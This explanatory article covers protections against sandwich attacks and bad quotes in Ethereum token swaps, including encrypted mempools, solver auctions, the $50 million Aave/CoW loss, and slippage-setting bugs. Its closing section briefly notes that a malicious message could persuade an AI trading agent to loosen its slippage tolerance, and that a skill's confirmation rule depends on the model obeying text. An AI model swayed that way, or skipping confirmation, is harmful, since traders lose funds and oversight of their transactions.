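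Traders choose how much to reveal. For swaps on the main exchanges, the default setting shows searchers the transaction's identifier, the pool, and that it is a swap. It withholds the direction, the size and the minimum, so an attacker doesn't know which way to push the price. The setting for the largest rebate reveals the transaction's whole data field, including the minimum. MEV-Share is meant for trades that follow the swap, but a searcher who learns about the swap there could try to place a trade ahead of it by another route. That could explain why most victims of private attacks had used auctions of this kind.

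### Encrypted mempools

Encryption could hide a swap without asking builders to keep a secret. The most developed proposal for Ethereum is LUCID, which Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026), in *EIP-8184*, specify as follows:

1. The trader encrypts the swap and publishes it with a signed ticket that pays the fees. The ticket can come from a different account, which hides who is trading.
2. A builder commits to the encrypted swap and its position when bidding to build a block.
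3. Once validators have voted for the block that records this commitment, the trader releases the decryption key. A "key publisher" can do this on the trader's behalf.
4. The next block executes the decrypted transactions first, in the order already fixed. They can normally use up to an eighth of its capacity.

Nobody can read the minimum until it is too late to insert a trade ahead of the swap. But an attacker can guess, commit an encrypted purchase in an earlier position, wait for the victim's key, and release their own key only if the guess was right.

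LUCID makes wrong guesses expensive. Each sender offers a fee for an early position, and higher fees go first. Senders who release their keys get back 127/128 of the fee, while those who don't lose all of it. If the attacker guesses correctly with probability p and a correct guess earns G, the attacker breaks even when

fee = pG / ((1 − p) + p/128)

If a trader offers at least this much, buying the position in front of their swap is unprofitable. The next table applies the formula to a $10,000 swap with a 0.5% tolerance, where G is at most $50.

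| Chance of a correct guess | Fee the trader must offer | Cost after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.55 | $0.04 |
| 50% | $49.61 | $0.39 |
| 90% | $420 | $3.28 |

The protection costs little for an unpredictable trader and more for someone who swaps the same tokens every day. The trader also has to estimate p, which depends on what the attacker knows. Senders can limit how many encrypted transactions go ahead of theirs, but a strict limit may delay the swap if others outbid them.

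*A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* argues that ordinary users could not manage these choices. They would need to pay for the ticket from an address that nobody could link to them, since an attacker who knew the sender could guess the swap more easily. Wallets would probably choose the settings, and might favour key publishers that paid them. The paper also describes a weakness in the committee vote on whether each key arrived in time. If the vote is nearly tied and some members vote both ways, the next builder can choose whether to include the transaction. The paper still takes no firm position for or against LUCID, because the cryptography for a better design isn't ready.

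LUCID is still a draft, and nobody can use it on Ethereum yet. In *h is for hardness*, the developers of Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum node, opposed making it a main feature of the Hegotá upgrade because they thought it immature. In mid-November 2026, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) did not list it among the proposals under consideration for Hegotá.

LUCID also depends on FOCIL, a mechanism that lets groups of validators require builders to include particular transactions. Core developers agreed on December 3 to drop FOCIL from Hegotá, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report. They still had to ratify the decision the following week. If they do, LUCID in its present form cannot be part of Hegotá.

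*Encrypted frame transactions*, by Thiery, proposes an alternative that builds on a different feature, which is still planned for Hegotá. The builder would fix the order of the whole block before anyone released a key, and the swap would execute in that same block. Senders could still hold their own keys, and those who did could withhold them.

### CoW Protocol orders

A private or encrypted swap still goes to the pools that the trader's software chose. With a signed order, the trader instead states acceptable terms in an off-chain message, and solvers compete to execute the order using any pool, their own tokens, or another trader's order.

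CoW Protocol, the system behind CoW Swap, uses these main fields:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `sellToken`, `buyToken` | The tokens to exchange | X and Y |
| `sellAmount` | The amount to sell | 10 X |
| `buyAmount` | The minimum output | 8.975 Y |
| `validTo` | The expiry, as a Unix time | 20 minutes from now |
| `kind` | Which of the two amounts is fixed | sell |
| `partiallyFillable` | Whether a solver may execute only part of the order | no |
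| `receiver` | The account that gets the output | the trader's own |

If the trader allows partial fills, the minimum scales with the amount sold. A solver that took 4 X would have to deliver at least 3.590 Y. By contrast, Uniswap version 3's router compares a partial fill with the full minimum. If `kind` is "buy", the output is fixed and `sellAmount` becomes the maximum input.

A trader pays no network fee for an order that expires unfilled, because the trader never sent a transaction. When a solver executes an order, it pays the network fee and accounts for it in the price it offers.

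In each auction, solvers state how much each order in their solution would receive. The protocol compares solutions mainly by surplus, the value they deliver beyond the traders' signed limits. If the winner offers 9.050 Y, the trader gets that amount less any protocol fees, and the solver bears the loss if the price moves before it executes the order.

The blockchain contract enforces only the expiry and the 8.975 Y minimum. CoW's organisers enforce the winning offer by approving solvers in advance and penalising those that deliver less than they promised. The trader therefore has to trust the organisers to run the auction fairly and police the solvers.

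Solvers also earn a reward for winning, based on how far their solution beats what the auction would have achieved without them. This encourages them to offer traders their best price instead of barely beating the next bid. But the reward is capped, and since December 2025 the cap has been tied to the protocol's revenue from the winning solution. If the only revenue were a fee of 2 basis points on a $10,000 order, or $2, a solver that could beat its nearest rival by $20 would have a reason to offer the trader less and keep about $18.

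### UniswapX orders and Permit2

UniswapX, Uniswap's own system for signed orders, can use a price that falls until somebody accepts it. In this form, called a Dutch order, the required output starts high and declines in a straight line. At time t, the trader must receive

output = start − (start − end) × (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

where the decline begins at t₀ and ends at t₁. After t₁ the output stays at its end value until the deadline, so the end value is the signed minimum.

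Suppose the order for 10 X starts at 9.100 Y and falls to 8.975 Y over 60 seconds. A solver can get 9.066 Y from the example pool and pays the equivalent of 0.010 Y in network fees.

| Seconds elapsed | Trader receives | Solver's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.100 Y | −0.044 Y |
| 12 | 9.075 Y | −0.019 Y |
| 24 | 9.050 Y | 0.006 Y |
| 36 | 9.025 Y | 0.031 Y |
| 48 | 9.000 Y | 0.056 Y |
| 60 | 8.975 Y | 0.081 Y |

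If two solvers have the same costs, neither can safely wait beyond 24 seconds, and the trader receives 9.050 Y. If the second solver can pay at most 9.010 Y, the first can wait until 36 seconds and pay 9.025 Y. A solver with no rivals waits the full minute and pays the minimum. UniswapX can also collect quotes beforehand and give the solver with the best quote a short exclusive period. The result then depends more on competition at the quoting stage.

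UniswapX collects the trader's X through Permit2, a Uniswap contract that manages allowances. The trader first gives Permit2 an ordinary allowance for the token. Each order then includes a signature that lets UniswapX take 10 X once, before a deadline, and only on that order's terms, including the minimum output, which an ordinary allowance doesn't set. But the allowance to Permit2 is often unlimited, so a thief who tricks the trader into signing a different message could take much more than 10 X.

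### When few solvers bid

In both systems, the trader's protection against a loose minimum depends largely on the second-best solver. A simple auction model shows how much. Suppose each solver can afford an output somewhere between the signed minimum and the undisturbed quote, with every value in that range equally likely. The best solver wins by matching the second-best, so with n solvers the trader recovers on average

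(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of the gap.

| Solvers bidding | Share of the gap returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 90% |

Two solvers that use the same public pools would have similar costs and could return nearly everything. Two that colluded could return nothing.

Real solver markets are concentrated. In *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, Zhang (2026) studied CoW Protocol from March 2025 to March 2026 to see what happened when the protocol changed its reward cap in December. The leading solver's share of trading value rose from 29.6% to 39.5%. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, rose from 0.176 to 0.241. This is equivalent to going from about six equal-sized solvers to four, although about 22 were active throughout. On UniswapX, the index rose from 0.365 to 0.522 at the end of December, equivalent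 to going from roughly three equal-sized solvers to two.

The new cap may not have caused the overall rise in concentration on CoW, which almost disappears when Zhang leaves out the leading solver, Rizzolver. A difference by order size remains, with concentration falling for orders below $10,000 and rising for those above $100,000, where solvers with large stocks of tokens have the greatest advantage. This pattern fits Zhang's model, but the test compares only four size groups, which have a one in 24 chance of falling in the predicted order at random.

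Prices did not measurably worsen as concentration rose. Zhang compared 333,264 trades on CoW and UniswapX with market prices from the same minute. The more credible of two estimates put the change on CoW at 2.8 basis points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 basis points or more.

That rules out the worst case, in which solvers went from returning the whole gap to keeping it and a trader with a 0.5% tolerance lost 50 basis points. But 7 basis points is also roughly the average loss to sandwich attacks in the public mempool, so solvers could have begun to keep that much without it showing in the study's results. The study's average also combines small orders, where competition increased, with large ones, where it decreased.

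Market share is an imperfect measure of competition because it doesn't show how close the losing bids were. A solver that always comes a close second wins nothing but still forces the winner to offer a good price. The claim that competition returns the gap is plausible for common tokens, which many solvers can obtain at similar cost. It is weakest for large orders and obscure tokens, where one solver may have much better access. Even strong competition may not help if every solver has poor access to the token. A minimum based on a bad quote, as in a CoW order of March 2026, would not stop the trade either.

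### Batch auctions with one clearing price

A batch auction collects orders over a short period and executes them all at the same price, so it doesn't matter which order came first. An attacker who bought and sold within the batch would do both at that price and gain nothing.

Traders swapping in opposite directions can also exchange tokens directly. Suppose one trader sells 10 X and another sells 6 Y in the same batch. If the example pool handles only the difference between them, the batch balances at a price of 0.961 Y per X. The first trader receives 9.610 Y, compared with 9.066 Y from the pool alone. The second receives 6.243 X instead of 5.644 X. The pool takes in only 3.757 X, so its price moves much less.

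A direct match between traders needs someone trading the other way at about the same time, which is common for popular pairs and rare for obscure ones. Any unmatched amount still has to go through a pool, where an attacker could trade before or after the whole batch. A solver that has committed to a price bears that risk and will usually send its transaction privately.

CoW began with batches of this kind, but since May 2025 several solvers have been able to win different parts of one auction, so a single set of prices no longer has to cover the whole batch. Keeping orders private may therefore contribute as much as batching to CoW Swap's low exposure to sandwich attacks.

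### Pools that resist sandwich attacks

A pool can also remove the profit from the attacker's second trade. Uniswap v4 allows this through hooks. One design guarantees that no swap gets a better price than the pool offered at the start of the block.

In the example attack, the attacker buys 0.524 Y for 0.529 X and sells it for 0.635 X after the victim's swap. Under the new rule, the sale could return no more than about 0.522 X, because 1 Y was worth 1 X when the block began. The attacker would lose about 0.007 X and would have no reason to attack. The victim could therefore keep a loose minimum and still receive 9.066 Y.

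The trader has to trust the hook's code instead of a builder or solver. The rule also denies the higher price to honest traders who happen to sell Y just after the victim. It applies only within one block, so an attacker could wait and sell in the next, where the starting price already reflects the victim's swap. Arbitrageurs might sell first, but attackers already accept that risk in the many private attacks that span several blocks.

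Liquidity providers would also have to move their tokens into the protected pool, but they earn fees from sandwich attacks. In the example, the attacker's two trades add about a tenth to the 0.030 X the victim pays in fees. *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) models a choice between two pools, one that prevents sandwich attacks perfectly and one that allows them. In the model, traders who understand the attacks consider them when choosing a pool, while others ignore them.

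Liquidity providers did better in the protected pool, though often only slightly, when the uninformed traders accounted for less than 1% of trading, but they tended to stay in the unprotected pool when that share was about 10%. Swaps have a larger price impact in a pool with few tokens, so a trader can lose more to price impact in a small protected pool than to the attack the pool prevents. In the example pool, price impact reduces the output of the 10 X swap by 0.904 Y, about ten times the most that an attacker could take at a 1% tolerance.

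## What happens when the quote itself is bad?

A trader's software calculates the minimum output from the quote, so if the quote is far too low, the minimum is too. On March 12, 2026, someone exchanged $50.4 million of dollar-backed deposits for about $36,000 of another token, and the swap met its signed minimum with 0.7% to spare.

The trader had deposited USDT with Aave, a lending protocol, and wanted to change the deposit to AAVE, the protocol's own token. Aave's web interface turned the request into a signed order on CoW Protocol, where solvers compete to execute orders. The winning solver redeemed the deposit for USDT, traded it for WETH, traded the WETH for AAVE, and deposited the AAVE in the trader's name.

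### The signed order

Ehsan1579, a pseudonymous analyst, reconstructed the order from public records in *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE* (2026). The order offered 50,432,688 USDT in deposit receipts for at least 324.95 AAVE. Aave's software had automatically set a tolerance of 1.21%, which implies a quote of about 329 AAVE. The trader received 327.24 AAVE.

The tolerance hardly mattered. Setting it to zero would have raised the minimum by about 4 AAVE, worth roughly $440.

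Martin Grabina, an engineer at Aave, gave a different quote in a post on the day of the swap, writing that CoW's public record showed fewer than 140 AAVE before fees and slippage. That does not fit the signed order, because a tolerance of 1.21% would have set the minimum at about 138 AAVE. Grabina also reported that the trader received 0.7% more than the minimum, which does fit, since the trader received 327.24 AAVE and the minimum was 324.95. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that CoW's own post-mortem put the quote at about 329 AAVE. The minimum was therefore almost certainly based on the higher figure. Either quote meant a loss of more than 99.9%.

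### Where the money went

The solver first sold the USDT for 17,957.81 WETH in a large Uniswap version 3 pool. It then put all the WETH into a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE, worth about $73,000 in total. SushiSwap uses the same formula as Uniswap version 2, with a 0.3% fee:

output = 331.632 × (0.997 × 17,957.81) / (17.653 + 0.997 × 17,957.81) = 331.305 AAVE

Ehsan1579 found this amount in the blockchain record. About 4 AAVE of it stayed in CoW's settlement contract, and the trader got the rest.

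A pool of this kind can never pay out more than it holds, so nearly all of the WETH bought very little AAVE. The first 1% of the WETH would have bought about 302 AAVE, and the rest added only 29.

The first trade was expensive too, although Ehsan1579 describes its price of 2,808 USDT per WETH as normal. Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* values the WETH it bought at about $38.2 million, so the trader had already lost some $12 million before reaching SushiSwap. Ehsan1579's other figures support the lower valuation. Ehsan1579 puts AAVE at about $110, and the SushiSwap pool priced it at 0.0532 WETH before the trade, so a WETH was worth roughly $2,060.

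Ehsan1579 places the bot's transaction immediately after the trader's, which would rule out the sandwich attack that some reports blamed. The formula supports this order, because applying it to the reserves that the SushiSwap pool held at the end of the previous block gives the amount the trader received. If the bot had bought AAVE from that pool first, the trader would have received less. Coin Metrics describes a bot that bought AAVE before the trader's swap and sold it afterwards, but also says that the bot did both in a single transaction, which could not have run both before and after the swap.

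The bot bought 128.57 AAVE (worth about $14,000 at market prices) elsewhere and sold it to the drained pool for about 17,930 WETH. It paid about 13,088 ether to the block builder and kept about 4,824, or roughly $10 million. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, the bot made another $2.6 million by correcting the price in the Uniswap pool. The trader would have lost essentially the same amount without the bot, because the swap finished before the bot traded.

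CoW also found signs that the swap had leaked. The solver submitted it privately, but the block explorer Etherscan gave it a label normally reserved for transactions seen in the public mempool. A leak would help explain how the bot reacted within the same block. But keeping the swap secret would not have improved the price, because the trader's own order had emptied the pool.

### Why only the worst quote survived

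Three solvers answered CoW's request for a quote. According to The Block's summary of the post-mortem, the best offers would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million. The trader would still have lost about 90%, but would have received well over a hundred times as much as in the offer they signed.

CoW tests quotes by simulating them, and its software rejected any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas. The better quotes exceeded that limit, which left only the offer of 329 AAVE. CoW said the limit was left over from older code and has since removed it.

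The best of the rejected routes, which offered a sale for $5 million, may have been impossible to execute even without the old ceiling. Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* says the route needed around 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum now allows in one transaction.

The bad quote could still have caused the loss by lowering the minimum. At a market price of $111.52, $5 million buys about 44,800 AAVE. If the software had applied its 1.21% tolerance to a quote of that size, the minimum would have been about 44,300 AAVE, and the SushiSwap route would have failed. The trader would have either received at least $4.9 million worth of AAVE or kept the deposit. An unrealistically low quote is more dangerous than an unrealistically high one because it lets the swap succeed at a terrible price, instead of making it fail at little cost to the trader.

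A second failure came after the trader signed. CoW held an auction for the order, and a firm that the post-mortem calls Solver E won with a much better route but never sent the transaction. Solver E won the next auction, again sent nothing, and then stopped bidding. Solver B, whose bids had worsened from one auction to the next, won the third auction and executed the swap.

CoW had no way to detect a solver that kept winning without delivering, and it was still investigating the cause when it published its findings. Solver E's winning bids did not raise the minimum in the signed order, so once that solver dropped out, the contract would accept any result above 324.95 AAVE.

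### Aave's and CoW's explanations

Both organisations published post-mortems on March 14. They agreed on most of the facts, and both pointed out that the trader had accepted a warning.

Aave attributed the loss mainly to an illiquid market. In *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, yyctrader reports Aave's argument that the price was already 99.9% below market value when the trader saw it, so the loss came from price impact, not slippage. Aave also said that its lending contracts were never at risk. It promised to return its fee, which it first estimated at about $600,000 and later put at $110,368.

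CoW agreed that nobody could have filled the order at a reasonable price, but it was more critical of its own part. It wrote that "technically correct is not the ceiling we should be building toward," and listed the gas ceiling, the undelivered auction wins and the possible leak.

CoW also mentioned that the order did not allow partial fills. Allowing them would not have fixed the limit, because the minimum would have shrunk in proportion to the amount filled, and the trader would still have agreed to pay up to about $155,000 for each AAVE.

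Ehsan1579 puts most of the blame on CoW's quoting and routing software, and the rest on Aave's interface. In the code Ehsan1579 examined, CoW counted a quote as reasonable if its network cost was positive and its output was not zero. A later check compared the order with the quote, so a bad quote made a bad order look correct. The settlement contract then compared the output with the signed minimum. None of these checks used an outside estimate of what the AAVE was worth.

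Aave's interface had also requested the quote without some of the instructions that the final order would contain. Ehsan1579 found that a programmer had disabled the function meant to add them, but did not show that the omission changed the price.

A later article by Ehsan1579 makes a more serious accusation. According to Flashbots' *The MEV Letter*, it says that Aave's interface displayed an optimistic quote while submitting a materially different order. This conflicts with Aave's statement that the trader saw the bad price. If the accusation is correct, the trader may have seen a reasonable amount of AAVE next to a warning of near-total loss, and would have had some reason to think the warning was a mistake.

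### The warning and the ticked box

The interface showed "High price impact (99.9%)" and would not continue until the trader ticked a box. According to *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (Antoine, 2026), the box read "I confirm the swap with a potential 100% value loss." Aave's internal records showed that the trader ticked it on a mobile device.

The interface must have compared the quote with a market value to calculate the 99.9%, so it could have blocked the swap, but its programmers had set it to ask for confirmation instead. In the code that Ehsan1579 cites, the confirmation box appears whenever the estimated loss is above 20%, so someone about to lose a quarter of a small trade would also have had to tick it.

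The warning also gave the loss as a percentage. CoW acknowledged that a person can click past "99%" without realizing what it means in dollars, especially on a phone or in a hurry. Antoine quotes the design engineer James Dawson, who argued that an interface should require more than a ticked box when someone is about to lose over $100,000. CoW and Aave discussed a mandatory waiting period for very large orders.

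One ignored warning is weak evidence of how well warnings work, because people who heed them leave no swap on the blockchain to count. This trader may also have wanted to lose the money. Some observers suspected a disguised transfer, since the wallet was new and the order would have bought about 3% of all AAVE through an interface meant for ordinary users. Antoine calls this evidence circumstantial. When The Block reported on the post-mortems, the trader had not contacted either organisation.

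### Checking against a reference price

A reference price is an estimate of fair value that does not come from the quote being checked. Software can use one to set a floor under the signed minimum:

lowest allowed minimum = amount sold × (price of token sold / price of token bought) × (1 − cap)

The cap is the largest loss the software allows. With USDT at $1 and AAVE at $111.52, the trader's deposit was worth about 452,000 AAVE. A 25% cap would have required a minimum of about 339,000 AAVE, more than a thousand times the minimum in the order. The next table compares the possible rules.

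| Basis of the minimum | Minimum output |
|---|---|
| Quote of 329 AAVE, less 1.21% | 324.95 AAVE |
| Rejected quote worth $5 million, less 1.21% | about 44,300 AAVE |
| Reference price, less 30% | about 317,000 AAVE |
| Reference price, less 25% | about 339,000 AAVE |
| Reference price, less 1.21% | about 447,000 AAVE |

No solver could have met the last three, so a reference price would have prevented the trade but not led to a better one. Someone who wanted that much AAVE would have had to buy it gradually and in several places, as Coin Metrics recommends for large orders.

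Aave seems to have had such a check before. Until December 2025, its interface sent these swaps through another service, ParaSwap. Rekt quotes Marc Zeller as saying that the old interface had a hard limit of about 30%. Zeller's firm had worked on Aave and had announced its departure nine days before the loss. Rekt found no evidence that anyone deliberately removed the limit when CoW replaced ParaSwap.

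Older code supports Zeller's account. In Bell's *BaseParaSwapSellAdapter*, the contract gets the prices of both tokens from an oracle, a source of price data for smart contracts, and calculates the fair output. If the signed minimum is more than a set percentage below that amount, the transaction reverts. Bell's *BaseParaSwapAdapter* fixes the percentage at 30%. This code is from Aave version 2, and the trader was using version 3, so it does not prove that the same check covered this kind of swap in 2025.

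Unlike a check in an interface, a check inside a contract still applies if the interface has a fault, and it uses the prices at the time of execution, so it can catch some minimums that were sensible when the trader signed them but have since gone stale. Suppose a trader signs a minimum of 8.975 Y for 10 X when the two tokens are worth the same. With a cap of 30%, the contract would reject the swap once X was worth more than 1.28 Y.

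Interfaces can also block a swap. The founder of DefiLlama, a decentralized finance data company, said that the company's LlamaSwap interface locks its buttons when someone attempts a trade like the one on Aave. According to TMGM's *Trader loses $50 million in slippage incident on Aave*, the founder credited this safeguard to a price service that the company had spent years building.

In July 2026, another trader swapped $2.01 million of ether and received tokens worth about $14,500, a loss of 99.3%. Because the swap went through, any minimum the trader signed was worth at most $14,500. The cause could have been a terrible quote with a tight tolerance, as on Aave, or a good quote with almost no minimum, as in the swap of 220,800 USDC in March 2025. Comparing the signed minimum directly with a reference price covers both cases. At a cap of 25%, the July trader's minimum would have had to be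 worth at least $1.5 million.

### Aave Shield and the cost of blocking

Aave responded to the March loss by announcing Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25%. To go ahead, a trader has to turn the protection off in the settings menu. Aave said this would prevent accidental confirmations while leaving people free to trade, according to BeInCrypto's *Aave Targets Swap Safety With New Feature After $50 Million Incident*.

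The trader in March could still have disabled Shield and lost the money. But disabling it takes a separate decision, outside the screens people click through to complete a swap.

A 25% cap also permits very large losses, such as $12.6 million on a $50.4 million order. By Coin Metrics' valuation, the trader lost about 24% on the Uniswap trade alone, so Shield would have allowed someone to sell the same USDT for WETH at that price. A dollar limit alongside the percentage would catch such orders and rarely affect small ones.

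In its first statement after the loss, CoW warned that blocking trades removes choice, which can matter in a market crash or when a dollar-backed token loses its value. Suppose such a token falls to 70 cents while the reference price is still $1. A sale at the true market price would look like a 30% loss, and the software would block it. If the token dropped to 50 cents before the holder found the setting to turn off the block or the reference price caught up, the delay would cost the holder 20 cents per token. The holder could turn off a block in an interface, but if the check were in a contract, they would have to find another way to sell.

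An error in the other direction weakens the protection. If the reference price is half the true value of the token being sold, a 25% cap permits a minimum worth only 37.5% of that value.

Reference prices can be wrong, as happened at Aave two days before the swap. According to Rekt, a configuration error made Aave's oracle value wstETH, a token that represents ether deposited with validators, about 2.85% below the market. Aave's contracts therefore treated 34 borrowers as having too little collateral and allowed other users to liquidate their positions. An error that small would make little difference to a 25% cap, but it could make a 1% cap reject a good swap. A reference price is therefore better suited to catching large errors, and the ordinary slippage tolerance to limiting small price changes after the quote.

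Many tokens have no reliable reference price, particularly new ones that trade in a single small pool. A swap service documented by Cosmos, a network of linked blockchains, returns an error if a route would move the price by more than 10%, if it would lose more than 10% of the input's dollar value, or if the service cannot calculate either figure. Developers can override all three rules with a setting called `allow_unsafe`. If they do, and the token has no outside price, the trader's only protection is a minimum calculated from the quote.

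## What goes wrong when software sets the limits?

The router can only check a swap against the numbers it receives, and traders usually let software choose those numbers. If a bug makes a limit too tight, swaps fail and developers soon notice. A bug that makes a limit too loose is harder to find, because the swap succeeds and the trader may never learn what it should have returned.

### A minimum of zero

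The simplest mistake is to pass zero as the minimum output. The security company Zellic found an example in Synthereum, which swapped collateral for a token called JRT. According to Zellic's *Swap lacks slippage and path checks*, the call to Uniswap's router contained the line `0, // no slippage check`, so the programmer knew what the argument was for. The swap could go through however little JRT it returned, and Zellic warned that a sandwich attack could be costly when swapping large amounts.

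The contract also didn't check that the swap ended in JRT. A minimum checks only the amount, so 1,000 units of a worthless token would satisfy a minimum meant for 1,000 JRT. Synthereum's developer, Jarvis, added both a minimum and a check on the final token.

ZetaChain, a blockchain that carries transactions between other blockchains, sometimes swaps a user's tokens to pay the network fee on another chain. Zellic's *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap* recommended letting the user set a minimum for that swap. The developers agreed that users might overpay, but kept the minimum at zero because the swap can be part of returning a user's money after a cross-chain transaction has failed. If the swap also failed, ZetaChain would abort the return and refund the user on its own blockchain. The user would then have to send another transaction to get the money back to where it started.

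This reason justifies a loose minimum, but not a minimum of zero. A stranded refund could well be worse than a bad price, because a swap that pays a network fee is usually small and the user can lose only the amount swapped. But with a minimum of half the fair value, the swap would still go through after almost any ordinary price movement, and the user could not lose more than half of that value. ZetaChain could also set aside the fee for a possible return before starting the transaction, so that the return would not depend on a swap.

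The developers kept the recommendation for possible later use and planned to monitor the pools' liquidity instead. Monitoring could identify pools too small to trade in safely, but it would not stop a sandwich attack, because all three trades can execute before the monitoring software next reads the pool.

Zellic found zeros again in Singularity, which deposits users' tokens in Uniswap pools and withdraws them. Zellic's *No slippage limit for Uniswap liquidity provision and removal* describes how an attacker could exploit a deposit:

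1. The attacker buys X until its price is above the range the user has chosen for the deposit.
2. Singularity deposits the user's tokens. At that price, the deposit consists entirely of Y.
3. The attacker sells X back, and the user's deposit buys some of it at an inflated price.

The attacker pays pool fees on both trades, so the attack is profitable only if the user's deposit covers a wide range and is large compared with the other deposits there. For withdrawals, Zellic expected that an attacker could change the mix of tokens the user received but not their total value. Zellic recommended including the minimums in the data that users sign, and Singularity fixed the problem.

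### A minimum calculated during the swap

A contract can also have a minimum that looks sensible but does nothing. In this simplified example, it asks the router for a quote and subtracts 1%:

```
uint expected = router.getAmountsOut(amountIn, path)[1];
uint minimum = expected * 99 / 100;
router.swapExactTokensForTokens(amountIn, minimum, path, recipient, deadline);
```

All three lines run when the swap executes, after a sandwich attacker's first trade. Suppose an attacker puts 50 X into the example pool just before a swap of 10 X. The contract then gets a quote of 4.159 Y instead of 9.066 Y and sets the minimum at 4.117 Y. The swap returns 4.159 Y and passes the check. The attacker then sells the Y back and gains about 5.4 X. A minimum of 8.975 Y, signed beforehand, would have cancelled the swap.

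This check can never fail on price because the router repeats the contract's calculation with the same reserves. The swap would pass even with a tolerance of zero. None of Zellic's three findings involves this error, but this conclusion follows from the pool's formula.

The remedy is to calculate the minimum before the trader signs. In Trading Strategy's *Source code for eth_defi.uniswap_v3.swap*, the Python library web3-ethereum-defi does this by reading the price from a recent block and writing the resulting minimum into the transaction as a fixed number. A contract that must calculate its own minimum needs a reference price from outside the pool.

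### Deadlines that never expire

Singularity's contract also chose its own deadlines, although Zellic's finding concerned only the minimums. It used `block.timestamp` for withdrawals and `block.timestamp + 2 minutes` for deposits. Inside a contract, `block.timestamp` is the time of the block that executes the transaction. If the transaction waits a week, its deadline also moves forward by a week, so both checks always pass.

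Setting a deadline two minutes after the current time works only if the trader's computer calculates it before the trader signs. The examples in Uniswap's *Swap Integration*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, do this by setting the deadline 20 or 30 minutes after the time on that computer's clock. A contract can pass `block.timestamp` to the router without harm if it has already checked a deadline that the user signed.

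Other software sets a fixed deadline so distant that it has no effect. ZetaChain used a deadline of 10^17 seconds after the start of 1970, which is roughly 3.2 billion years away. The distant deadline probably matters little here, because ZetaChain's own software makes the call while processing a transaction, so the swap does not wait in a mempool.

The same choice is riskier in Trading Strategy's web3-ethereum-defi library, which prepares transactions for traders to sign and send. Its *uniswap_v2.swap* sets the default deadline to 2^63, a timestamp about 292 billion years away. The library's version 3 function has no practical deadline by default either, and the documented examples never set one.

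The library's default tolerance for version 2 pools, 0.1 basis points (0.001%), has the opposite problem. In the example pool, someone else's swap of about 0.0005 X would be enough to cancel a swap of 10 X. A developer would soon notice this and raise the tolerance, as the library's own examples do. An endless deadline causes no such failures, so a developer can easily leave it in place. At the volatility assumed earlier, a swap still pending after 30 days would have an average gap of about 8%, even with a tolerance close to zero.

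### Confused units

Software tools express slippage tolerance in different units. Trading Strategy and the swap service of Coinbase, a large US exchange, use basis points. Uniswap's service for developers uses a percentage, as does a web component from Base, Coinbase's layer-2 network. The component's documentation specifies "not basis points". The programming library viem uses a decimal fraction.

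| Software | How to write 0.5% | Tolerance if a developer enters 50 by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| web3-ethereum-defi | 50 | 0.5%, as intended |
| Coinbase's swap service | 50 | 0.5%, as intended |
| Uniswap's swap service | 0.5 | 50% |
| Base's web component | 0.5 | 50%, if accepted |
| viem | 0.005 | 5,000%, if accepted |

A developer who moves code from Coinbase's service to Uniswap's and forgets to convert the 50 would therefore allow a loss of half the output. Until August 2026, Uniswap would have caught this mistake, because it returned no pool quote for a tolerance above 20%. Uniswap's *Removal of API AMM slippageTolerance Cap* (2026) explains that the missing quotes were misleading and kept developers from offering wider ranges. Since August 21, the service has accepted any tolerance from 0 to 100%. If a developer copied Coinbase's default of 100 basis points unchanged, the tolerance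 would be 100% and the minimum output would be zero.

Mistakes that make the limit too tight are easier to find. Entering 0.5 in web3-ethereum-defi sets a limit of 0.005%, and most swaps in a busy pool would fail. Coinbase's service accepts only whole numbers, according to docs.rs' *Struct SlippageBps*, so it would reject 0.5.

Documentation can also mislead. Coinbase describes its tolerance as the largest acceptable "price impact", but a 1% setting would not have blocked the Aave trade, which had a price impact of 99.9%, because the quote already included that impact. Trading Strategy warns developers in its version 3 code against a tolerance of zero and recommends the default of "0.1 bps", but the default in that code is 15.

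### Swap tools for AI agents

An AI trading agent is a language model connected to software that can request quotes and send transactions. The model may set the slippage tolerance itself, so these mistakes can happen on any swap, not just when a developer writes the code.

Coinbase's AgentKit gives a model a `swap` action, which Coinbase says also handles token approvals automatically. The action uses Coinbase's swap service, which applies a 1% slippage tolerance if the request doesn't specify one. An older AgentKit action, `trade`, accepted only the two tokens and an amount, so the model could not loosen the tolerance even if a malicious message persuaded it to try (Coinbase).

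Uniswap offers skills, which it describes as instructions and references that a coding agent loads while writing software. The resulting code does the trading, so a mistake in a skill's examples can spread to many programs. In a copy of the swap skill from about July 2026, one example deducts a fee for the developer from each swap. It sets a minimum of zero for both the swap and the step that sends the trader the remaining tokens. An agent that copied this example would repeat Synthereum's error. The code simulates the transaction before sending it, but the simulation shows only whether the swap would revert, not whether the price is fair. Uniswap updated the skill on August 21, 2026, and may have corrected the example.

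Uniswap Labs' *Uniswap Swap Integration* says that the skill requires user confirmation before every transaction and that "this cannot be bypassed". But the skill consists of text instructions, so confirmation depends on the model following them. The skill's example of an automated script loads a private key, requests a quote and sends the swap without asking anyone for confirmation.

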